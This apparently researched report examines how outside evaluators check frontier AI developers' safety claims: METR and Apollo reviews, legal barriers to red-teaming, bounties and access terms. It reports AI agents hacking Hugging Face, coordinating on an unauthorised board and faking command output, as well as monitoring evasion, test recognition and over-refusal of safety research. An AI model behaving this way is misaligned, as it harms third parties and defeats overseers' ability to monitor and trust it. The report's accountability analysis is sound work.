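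METR's sharpest disagreement with Anthropic came in November 2026, after it had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and judged that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

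Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised an analysis from Anthropic within weeks. Both of his reasons for the redactions are plausible, but outsiders now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

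The blogger thezvi criticised the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, without any special access. Part of Anthropic's case was that it would notice if its models misbehaved widely. thezvi replied that a model had had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation, and that Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after incidents at OpenAI. This is a good objection, and it required only public facts and reading 186 pages. thezvi also pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

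### Tests inside and between companies

In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. The researcher found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about, and Anthropic has since fixed some.

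METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, but expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

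According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence on the agents' abilities included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's infrastructure. To assess the agents' motives, METR looked at real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately. It put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misalignment, consistent with its criticism of Anthropic's assessment. METR had to trust the companies on some points, including their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' written reasoning to look legible. The *Progress Report*, which METR wrote for its supporters, calls the assessment the most rigorous independent one of its kind to date. It doesn't mention any changes the four companies made as a result.

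In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. Because each company used its own tests, neither learned whether the other's published results could be reproduced. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results appeared, so some of the findings were already about older models.

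Government institutes have prompted some of the clearest fixes. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards. It also found that earlier Claude models were especially prone to refuse work on AI safety research. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 is significantly better in this respect, and METR dropped a minor objection to that claim after Anthropic privately explained the cause. Developers seem to act faster on a specific flaw than on criticism of their reasoning, probably because they can fix a flaw without retracting anything they have published.

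### No replications and few corrections

None of these ten checks was a true replication. Five were new tests or analyses: METR's work on Anthropic's monitoring, the Frontier Risk Report, METR's November study of Anthropic's pace, the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the government institutes' testing. Four were reviews of reasoning: the DeepMind review and METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The tenth, thezvi's post, was public criticism. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, and they would not include unpublished reruns. Looser replication does happen on ordinary benchmarks, where different organisations sometimes score the same model.

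In the published accounts of these checks, no developer withdrew a headline safety conclusion as a result. Some smaller corrections followed, such as Anthropic's revisions to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. METR expected Anthropic to correct its statement about the staff survey and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

Other corrections had no clear link to an outside check. Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and narrowed one of its claims three days later. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) clarifies in its changelog that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system, but gives no reason for the change.

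Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low. In its February report, Anthropic had overlooked the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. Contractors had held 133 million chats there with the biological-weapons filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The change in rating was a bigger correction than any that METR's reviews produced. METR had reviewed the February report's section on automated research but not its sections on chemical and biological weapons, so it could not have caught the problem.

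Part of the reason for the lack of withdrawals may be that the conclusions were right, since METR agreed with most of those it reviewed. But METR's agreement depended heavily on information from Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They say an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

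### What a replication would need

Outsiders would struggle to repeat most published tests because the reports leave out necessary settings. *Evaluation Cards* examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, and 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. Nearly 94% omitted the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and nearly 96% omitted the maximum output length. Every result from tests of agents lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. For the 180 combinations with results from both developers and outsiders, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied an average of 16.6%.

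These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a setting mentioned deep in a system card might be missing from the project's database. But the list of settings is minimal and leaves out the hardware and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so even a complete entry wouldn't guarantee the same score on a rerun.

A checker also needs access to the right model. Charnock and colleagues write that outside evaluators have typically tested checkpoints through an API, a connection for sending prompts and receiving answers. The developer can close that connection or switch it to a newer checkpoint. Working inside the company doesn't always solve this. When METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research went into OpenAI to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they could not query the model involved.

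Several reporting standards would help with the missing settings. *Evaluation Cards*, released in June 2026, combines records of what a benchmark measures, how it was run and which model was tested. It traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers to accuracy on a smaller version called MATH-500. It also flags missing settings, thin documentation, results from a single party and scores that may not be comparable. It gives no grades and penalises nobody, so a developer that leaves out a setting faces only the embarrassment of a visible gap. It builds its records mostly from published material, so it can reveal a missing setting but usually can't supply it.

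STREAM, the proposed standard for chemical and biological tests, covers less ground but is closer to what a system card contains. It asks developers to report how they built and scored each test, which version of the model they ran and how they tried to draw out its abilities. Navaie proposes a broader code for safety research, with independent verification as one of its eight principles and a four-level scale of disclosure for results too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full. In a trial on eight papers, scores under the code had an agreement of 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This suggests that people can apply the code consistently, but not that it would lead anyone to attempt a replication.

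Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer that withholds evidence disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and let trusted reviewers see it where possible. Anthropic could do this with the unpublished sequences from its RNA task, but to rerun the test, a reviewer would also need the checkpoint that Anthropic tested. A reporting standard can identify that checkpoint, but only the developer can keep it and give the reviewer access.

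## What does testing a model without the developer's invitation cost, and what does it pay?

An uninvited researcher starts with an ordinary customer account and whatever model the developer has released. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of the obstacles that researcher faces. Some of its 23 authors had tested models this way themselves, so they knew the obstacles well and had an interest in removing them. Part of their evidence comes from informal conversations with colleagues, which they acknowledge left out anyone the obstacles had already deterred.

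### Getting permission

To test whether a model's safeguards work, a researcher has to ask it for things that the developer's usage policy forbids. Breaching that policy also breaches the terms of service, so the developer can close the researcher's account or sue. Longpre and colleagues compared seven developers' policies and found that at least six, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of this research. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced the rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

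Some of the companies promised not to sue people who found traditional security faults, such as a way into someone else's account. But Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over who counted as acting in good faith. Cohere allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks but made no explicit legal promise, according to the authors' summary of their proposal, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, although the authors thought the new wording left its scope somewhat unclear.

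The terms were still restrictive in 2026. OpenAI forbids customers to reverse engineer its models, extract output automatically or bypass its safety mitigations. Read literally, the ban on automatic extraction covers the scripts that any large evaluation needs, although OpenAI also sells an API for that kind of use. Under OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, anyone who circumvents its safeguards may lose access or face other penalties. Before sending a prompt, a careful researcher also has to read at least two more documents listed on OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page, a vulnerability disclosure policy that defines good faith and a policy that covers research access.

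Anthropic's policy permits security research if the user owns the system, has the owner's authorization, or is working within an authorized bug bounty or disclosure programme. People whose work triggers Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards can apply for adjusted access. The exception for security research is in the part of the policy on attacking computers, and the ban on developing weapons is in a separate part. A researcher who asks Claude for help with a pathogen to see whether it refuses therefore can't rely on the exception.

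*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful guide to Google's and xAI's terms. The researchers compared five developers' terms in November 2025 and found no changes by January 2026. All five banned abuse of the platform, which often included bypassing guardrails or evading a ban. Google's rules were short, vague and spread over several documents. OpenAI required its approval for any national security use, but the researchers found no link for requesting it. They conclude that the terms prohibit red-teaming by outsiders. That may be too strong for OpenAI, given its promise to academics, but a university lawyer could easily reach the same conclusion.

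Davidson and colleagues did not cover Meta, but the 2024 comparison found that Meta could revoke access even to Llama 2, a model anyone could download.

Restrictive terms also affect what researchers choose to study. Longpre and colleagues report that some don't know how a company will react, so they pick milder problems, for instance testing text when images would show the danger more clearly. Many wait to see what happens to whoever goes first.

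### Losing the account

The most likely penalty is account suspension. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. Nobody else can therefore check how many cases there were or whether the companies had a good reason.

Longpre and colleagues describe one case, that of their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him twice. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those as well and kept his subscription fees. Longpre and colleagues put the cost of repeated suspensions at hundreds of dollars. In the *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation*, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, was unimpressed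 by this evidence because Southen had finished his work and nobody had compared the expense with a normal research budget.

The same document gives a better example of a suspension policy limiting research. A team testing jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main study and ran only a smaller experiment on it, because repeated attempts led to suspension. The team also tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots and reported no trouble, which fits Longpre and colleagues' remark that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

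Nobody has published a count of suspended researchers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Most presumably belonged to people with no interest in safety research, but if one ban in 10,000 fell on a researcher acting in good faith, that would be 145 researchers in six months. For someone whose other projects use the same account, losing access matters much more than losing a few hundred dollars in fees.

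### Legal exposure and the copyright request

A lawsuit is less likely but would cost far more. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorization, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue someone who bypasses a technical lock on its copyrighted work. Fraud law may also apply, because studying an AI system can involve impersonation. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that researchers and policymakers don't yet understand this risk well.

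Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy against bringing criminal charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it wasn't written to cover research on a model's biased or harmful answers. OpenAI has accused The New York Times of hacking in a court filing, but the Times was already suing it over copyright, so an academic can't infer much from that case about the chance of a lawsuit.

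In 2023 a petitioner asked the Copyright Office to exempt research on bias in generative AI from section 1201. Academics and a security industry group, the Hacking Policy Council, then asked for the exemption to cover all "trustworthiness" research, including work on harmful outputs. Security researchers had won a similar exemption years earlier. In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights recommended refusing the request, and the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

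The Register agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. She refused because she doubted that section 1201 applied to it at all:

- A researcher who opens a new account after a ban uses a valid password. Most courts that have considered the question don't count this as bypassing a lock.
- A limit on how fast users can send prompts only makes them wait.
- The system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt. The model answers when it shouldn't, but the researcher hasn't disabled anything.

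The Register of Copyrights concluded that the real obstacle to AI security research was the companies' control of their own platforms, which a copyright exemption would not change. An official at the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that refusing the exemption was not a judgement on the policy behind the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

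The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another federal agency, supported an exemption. It agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could break the law. It also gave weight to academics who said section 1201 deterred them. The Register replied that these academics had named no project that anyone had dropped because of section 1201.

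The refusal was partly good news for researchers, because the official who advises on section 1201 thinks ordinary jailbreaking probably falls outside it. She worried that granting an exemption would imply that the section does cover jailbreaking. A court could still disagree with her, and her reasoning doesn't cover computer fraud or breach of contract. Petitions for the next round of exemptions closed in August 2026, and supporters' evidence is due on December 7, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Renewed exemptions from that round will start in October 2027, so a new one probably couldn't take effect before then.

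### Computing, checkpoints and models that change

Repeating an evaluation can take a lot of computing, especially when the result is close to a threshold. Suppose a researcher wants to check a score like Anthropic's 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80. If each attempt is independent and simply passes or fails, the number of attempts needed for a 95% margin of error of one percentage point is:

1.96² × 0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,900

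At a hypothetical $2 per attempt, that would cost nearly $12,000 before wages. A $1,000 grant of credits would buy 500 attempts, which would give a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, far too wide to tell 0.81 from 0.80. Proving that a jailbreak exists, by contrast, takes only one successful attempt.

Relying on a developer's credits is also risky because the developer can withdraw them. Adan and colleagues therefore classify an evaluator that runs on provider credits as only partly controlling its resources, while one with a philanthropic grant controls them for as long as the grant lasts. They cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power. In the African projects and joint government exercises they studied, groups that designed tests but didn't control the resources to run them were at most partly independent.

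Researchers working without the developer's invitation can't buy access to an unreleased checkpoint. Even with a released model, a refusal can be hard to interpret. Longpre and colleagues point out that a filter may have blocked the question, the model may have declined to answer, or the website may have cut the answer off. A researcher who can't tell these apart doesn't know which safeguard worked, which matters when a system card makes a claim about the model alone.

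The model may also change during the study. Academics told the U.S. Copyright Office that companies had altered or retired models while researchers were testing them, sometimes without announcing it, and had cut off access to technical details of the output that researchers had been using. A researcher who follows the usual security practice waits about 90 days after reporting a flaw before publishing it, and peer review takes longer. By then the developer can say, perhaps correctly, that the result describes a model nobody uses.

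### Safe harbors and the developers' objections

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. One is a legal safe harbor, under which the developer would not sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed its published rules. The developer would treat the research as authorized under the computer fraud law, waive conflicting terms of service and make no claim under section 1201. If someone else sued, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

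Under a technical safe harbor, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts. It would review research proposals independently and promptly, offer an appeals process, and restore accounts suspended by mistake. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the rules cover;
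- report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal;
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users;
- stop testing if they came across other people's private data, report it and delete their copies.

Above all, the authors thought the company should not be the only judge of good faith, since it could otherwise withdraw the protection from the researchers whose findings embarrassed it most. Brundage and colleagues likewise oppose blanket immunity. They suggest that researchers show afterwards that they met the conditions, and that developers promise not to retaliate. Developers could do all this by contract without waiting for a law. Davidson and colleagues similarly propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

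Developers have reason to be cautious, because a person who wants instructions for a weapon can claim to be doing research, and the request will look the same. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, so anyone who breaks the law or the rules loses it. They add that strict enforcement mostly deters honest people, while attackers carry on anyway. These arguments are persuasive for insults, bias and most fraud, but less so for biological weapons, because a company that discovers bad faith afterwards can't take back what the model revealed.

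The authors' other suggestion is better for those cases. Trusted universities or nonprofits would approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institutions' own accounts, and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has similarly shared social media data through the University of Michigan. The authors admit that this would fail if companies accepted only a few partners or left out the most critical ones.

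Publishing a finding can also be dangerous, especially if the developer has no fix. A 90-day delay suits software that a company can patch, but retraining a model may take longer and may not remove the flaw. Longpre and colleagues' rules only partly address this danger, by letting researchers withhold details that would be illegal to release. Some researchers already share sensitive results only with close contacts, which limits the danger but makes the work harder for others to check.

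The remaining objection is cost. Companies need staff to read applications, answer reports and investigate disputed suspensions, and the authors accept that some access programmes may have a backlog. The Register also raised the concern that the computing costs of unauthorized testing could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services. This is mostly not a problem when researchers pay for their own prompts. Universities would take on some of the staff work if they approved applicants, and companies of this size could hire more people to do the rest.

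More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). A year after the proposal, its authors said that still no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators. Their recommendation is slightly less independent than it looks, because Bommasani and Percy Liang, one of the report's senior advisers, also co-wrote the original proposal.

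### Why reporting a flaw differs from reporting a bug

A researcher who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell. In 2025, 34 authors proposed a common system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. According to Longpre and Appel's summary of the proposal, many researchers reported nothing, or told only one developer about a flaw that affected several.

Software companies have procedures for security bugs. Typically a researcher finds a mistake in one company's code, shows how to trigger it and waits for a patch. AI flaws often don't fit this pattern. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on competitors' models, and other companies may have built products on any of them. The flaw may also appear in only some answers, so a single example doesn't show how serious it is.

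The proposed report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy the behaviour violates. For flaws in a model's answers, it would also estimate how often the bad answer appears. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every affected developer and, after a delay, to the public. For especially sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time. Researchers could report to developers anonymously, which would offer some protection from retaliation.

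This would be a clear improvement for someone who has found a dangerous behaviour, but it fits less well when the fault is in the evaluation. Suppose an outsider shows that a scoring script counted some dangerous answers as refusals. The model may have violated a policy, but it matters more that the published score is wrong and that other scores from the same script may be wrong too. A form for reporting model behaviour has no obvious place for such an error. The Center could add one and require the developer to publish a correction or explain why it disagrees.

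### What developers pay for

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI judged in 2025 that they had kept this promise unevenly, with some paying for reports of security flaws but few strongly encouraging safety research. Longpre and Appel likewise found that developers often limited their bug bounties to security.

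Some bounties cover safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden questions. OpenAI offered the same amount that year to the first person whose universal jailbreak got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Both companies chose who could take part. OpenAI's researcher access programme has offered up to $1,000 in credits, which help pay for computing but aren't income. Longpre and colleagues found that such programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and that researchers strongly suspected that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

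If a developer says in a system card that its safeguards reliably block help with biological weapons, a universal jailbreak that gets past them is good evidence against the claim. But the bounty pays for the new attack, whether or not it contradicts anything published. It would pay nothing to a researcher who showed that the developer had tested the wrong checkpoint, set a human baseline too high or drawn a reassuring conclusion from a weak test. Those faults matter more for claims about what a model can do, such as Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2.

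This choice is understandable because developers can fix a jailbreak without retracting anything they have published, while a refuted evaluation might force them to reconsider a release. Jailbreaks are also easier to judge because the model either answers the questions or doesn't, whereas competent people can disagree for months about a baseline.

A replication bounty would pay someone to repeat a named result. If it paid only for failures, a researcher with a 20% chance of overturning the result would need a prize of five times the cost of the work to break even on average. Paying only for failures would also tempt researchers to describe a small discrepancy as a refutation. A fixed fee for any competent replication, agreed before the work starts, would avoid much of this. A smaller bonus could reward a confirmed error, much as the academic ERROR programme does.

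The payer would also need to choose which results to replicate, because researchers would otherwise pick whichever were cheapest to rerun. Someone other than the developer should decide whether the replication succeeded, using a margin of error set in advance. Even a large bounty would attract only checks of the parts that are already public unless the developer also supplied the checkpoint and test materials.

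### How far open-weight models escape these limits

Many of these problems disappear when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Researchers can then run the model on their own computers, so no company can suspend their account or change the model during a study. They can also examine its internal workings, remove its safeguards and give another team the same copy. Longpre and colleagues found that uninvited testing was concentrated on OpenAI's widely used models and Meta's downloadable Llama models. The Register of Copyrights noted that nobody had shown her an example of section 1201 hindering research on an open model.

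Researchers still need computing power, and a licence can impose conditions. For example, Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's output in intellectual property litigation. Enforcing such a term against someone who already has a copy is harder than closing an account, but a university would probably want to comply.

Research on open models can help test closed ones, because flaws often transfer. Andy Zou and colleagues developed strings of odd-looking text that defeated the safeguards of open models, then found that some also worked on ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Bard. Researchers who do most of their work on open models need to send fewer forbidden prompts from their accounts with developers. But that work can't show whether Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 correctly, because checking the scores requires access to Mythos 5.1.

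## What do evaluators accept in return for access?

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer invites them, and the developer decides who gets access, what they see, how long they have and what they may publish. In exchange for accepting these terms, the evaluator gets evidence that nobody else outside the company has. It also needs to be invited back, because new models come out every few months and a study of the last one is soon out of date. An evaluator therefore risks losing future access by being difficult, even if nobody threatens it.

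### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented example is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the platform during a test of their hacking ability. On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

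OpenAI planned a two-day visit. After the investigators questioned how their data had been put together, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the unauthorised message board where the attack was organised. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. If they had left after two days, they would have relied on roughly a fifth of the transcripts, selected by the company they were investigating.

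The agreement allowed seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the hacking test itself had contributed. Six resembled questions that METR had already said such an investigation should ask. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was a fair question but also one that might move some of the blame from the model to the test. (An estimated 30–40% of the test's targets were impossible to hack in the intended way, which pushed agents towards cheating.)

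Three other topics on METR's list were out of scope: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes. OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. By its own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after July 13.

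About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using the model. There may have been good security reasons for this, but it meant that the investigators could not change an agent's instructions to see whether it would still join the attack.

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. If all three people were there throughout, that comes to about $22,000 per person per day. Each would have had to read about 72 of the 1,300 transcripts a day, many of them millions of words long, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not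 rule out that the model had misled it. A rival developer's model would have had less in common with the attackers, but OpenAI would have had to show its secrets to a competitor to use one.

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that wasn't already public. The private version of the report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

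In a footnote, the authors add that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their claims and conclusions. Few evaluators have admitted to this pressure so plainly. Readers can't tell which sentences were softened because of it. The factual claims were probably unaffected, since the authors vouch for them, but emphasis is easier to shift and few readers would notice.

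### Was the investigation independent?

Critics argued that the report was not independent, because OpenAI had chosen the questions, the dates and most of the evidence, could cut the text, and could decide not to invite anyone next time. They doubted that any other industry would call such a report independent, and objected that OpenAI could still take credit for allowing one. Some also thought that the investigators should have examined the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, which was arguably more alarming than the attack on Hugging Face.

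The best reply is the investigators' findings. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored, and that agents had faked the output of some commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts. No outsider could have learned this without the transcripts, and none of it makes OpenAI look good. METR's earlier three-week pilot at Anthropic had a similar result. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from monitoring entirely. Someone who didn't know Anthropic's systems would have been unlikely to try that.

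Under Adan and colleagues' definition of independence, the investigators controlled most of their methods, all or nearly all of their interpretation and only part of how they communicated it. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did that week. It gives little information about how well OpenAI had prevented or handled the incident, because the investigators had agreed not to ask about that.

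METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for another review at OpenAI, which overlapped with this one. Between July 21 and August 11, one researcher from each organisation tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review may well have made OpenAI safer, but it gave everyone else much less information than the Hugging Face report did. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be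 more transparent.

### The promises of September

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators permanently. The evaluators would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors, and could publish key findings "without editorial control". On September 12 Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI also said assessors should have "editorial independence".

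Evaluators had been asking for this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. According to Apollo, tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also learn during training to recognise a test. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 2% of cases early in one phase of training and in over 20% later. Someone who tests only the released model doesn't see that change happen.

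Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported on September 22 that OpenAI had not yet named a partner or set terms of access. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation but did not specify how to carry it out.

On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two anonymous sources said the companies had wanted strict editorial control as recently as October 5 and feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the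 same time. Reuters also saw a contract that prevents an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

OpenAI answered that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms it had agreed with METR and Redwood for the monitoring review, which became public nine days later, differed from that practice. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which leaves open the possibility that it accurately described some of them.

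The worry about secrets is legitimate, because knowing how a company trains its models helps a competitor. Evaluators often need the same information to judge whether the training encouraged deception. Charnock and colleagues add that a court may be able to demand documents once a developer has shared them. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a reason to keep its incident reports from evaluators, even if it trusts them completely.

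### OpenAI's four evaluators

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that have quite different jobs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. It will choose its own priorities within that run, and intends to assess OpenAI's monitoring a second time. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.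 The work may still be useful, but a company that helps debug a training run is poorly placed to judge that run as an outsider.

Apollo's task comes closest to checking a safety claim. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo would work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI divides this issue into four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

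The main terms are these:

- **Scope.** Apollo may examine only the agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Within them it gets relevant code and data, results from reinforcement learning, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints.
- **Withholding.** OpenAI may refuse information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It may not refuse merely because the information is unfavourable.
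- **Staff.** Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
- **Working conditions.** Apollo works on OpenAI's computers and must keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).
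- **Reports.** Apollo will publish two. One is on training incentives, and the other covers evaluations, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. Both will list the questions that it couldn't assess.
- **Redaction.** OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.
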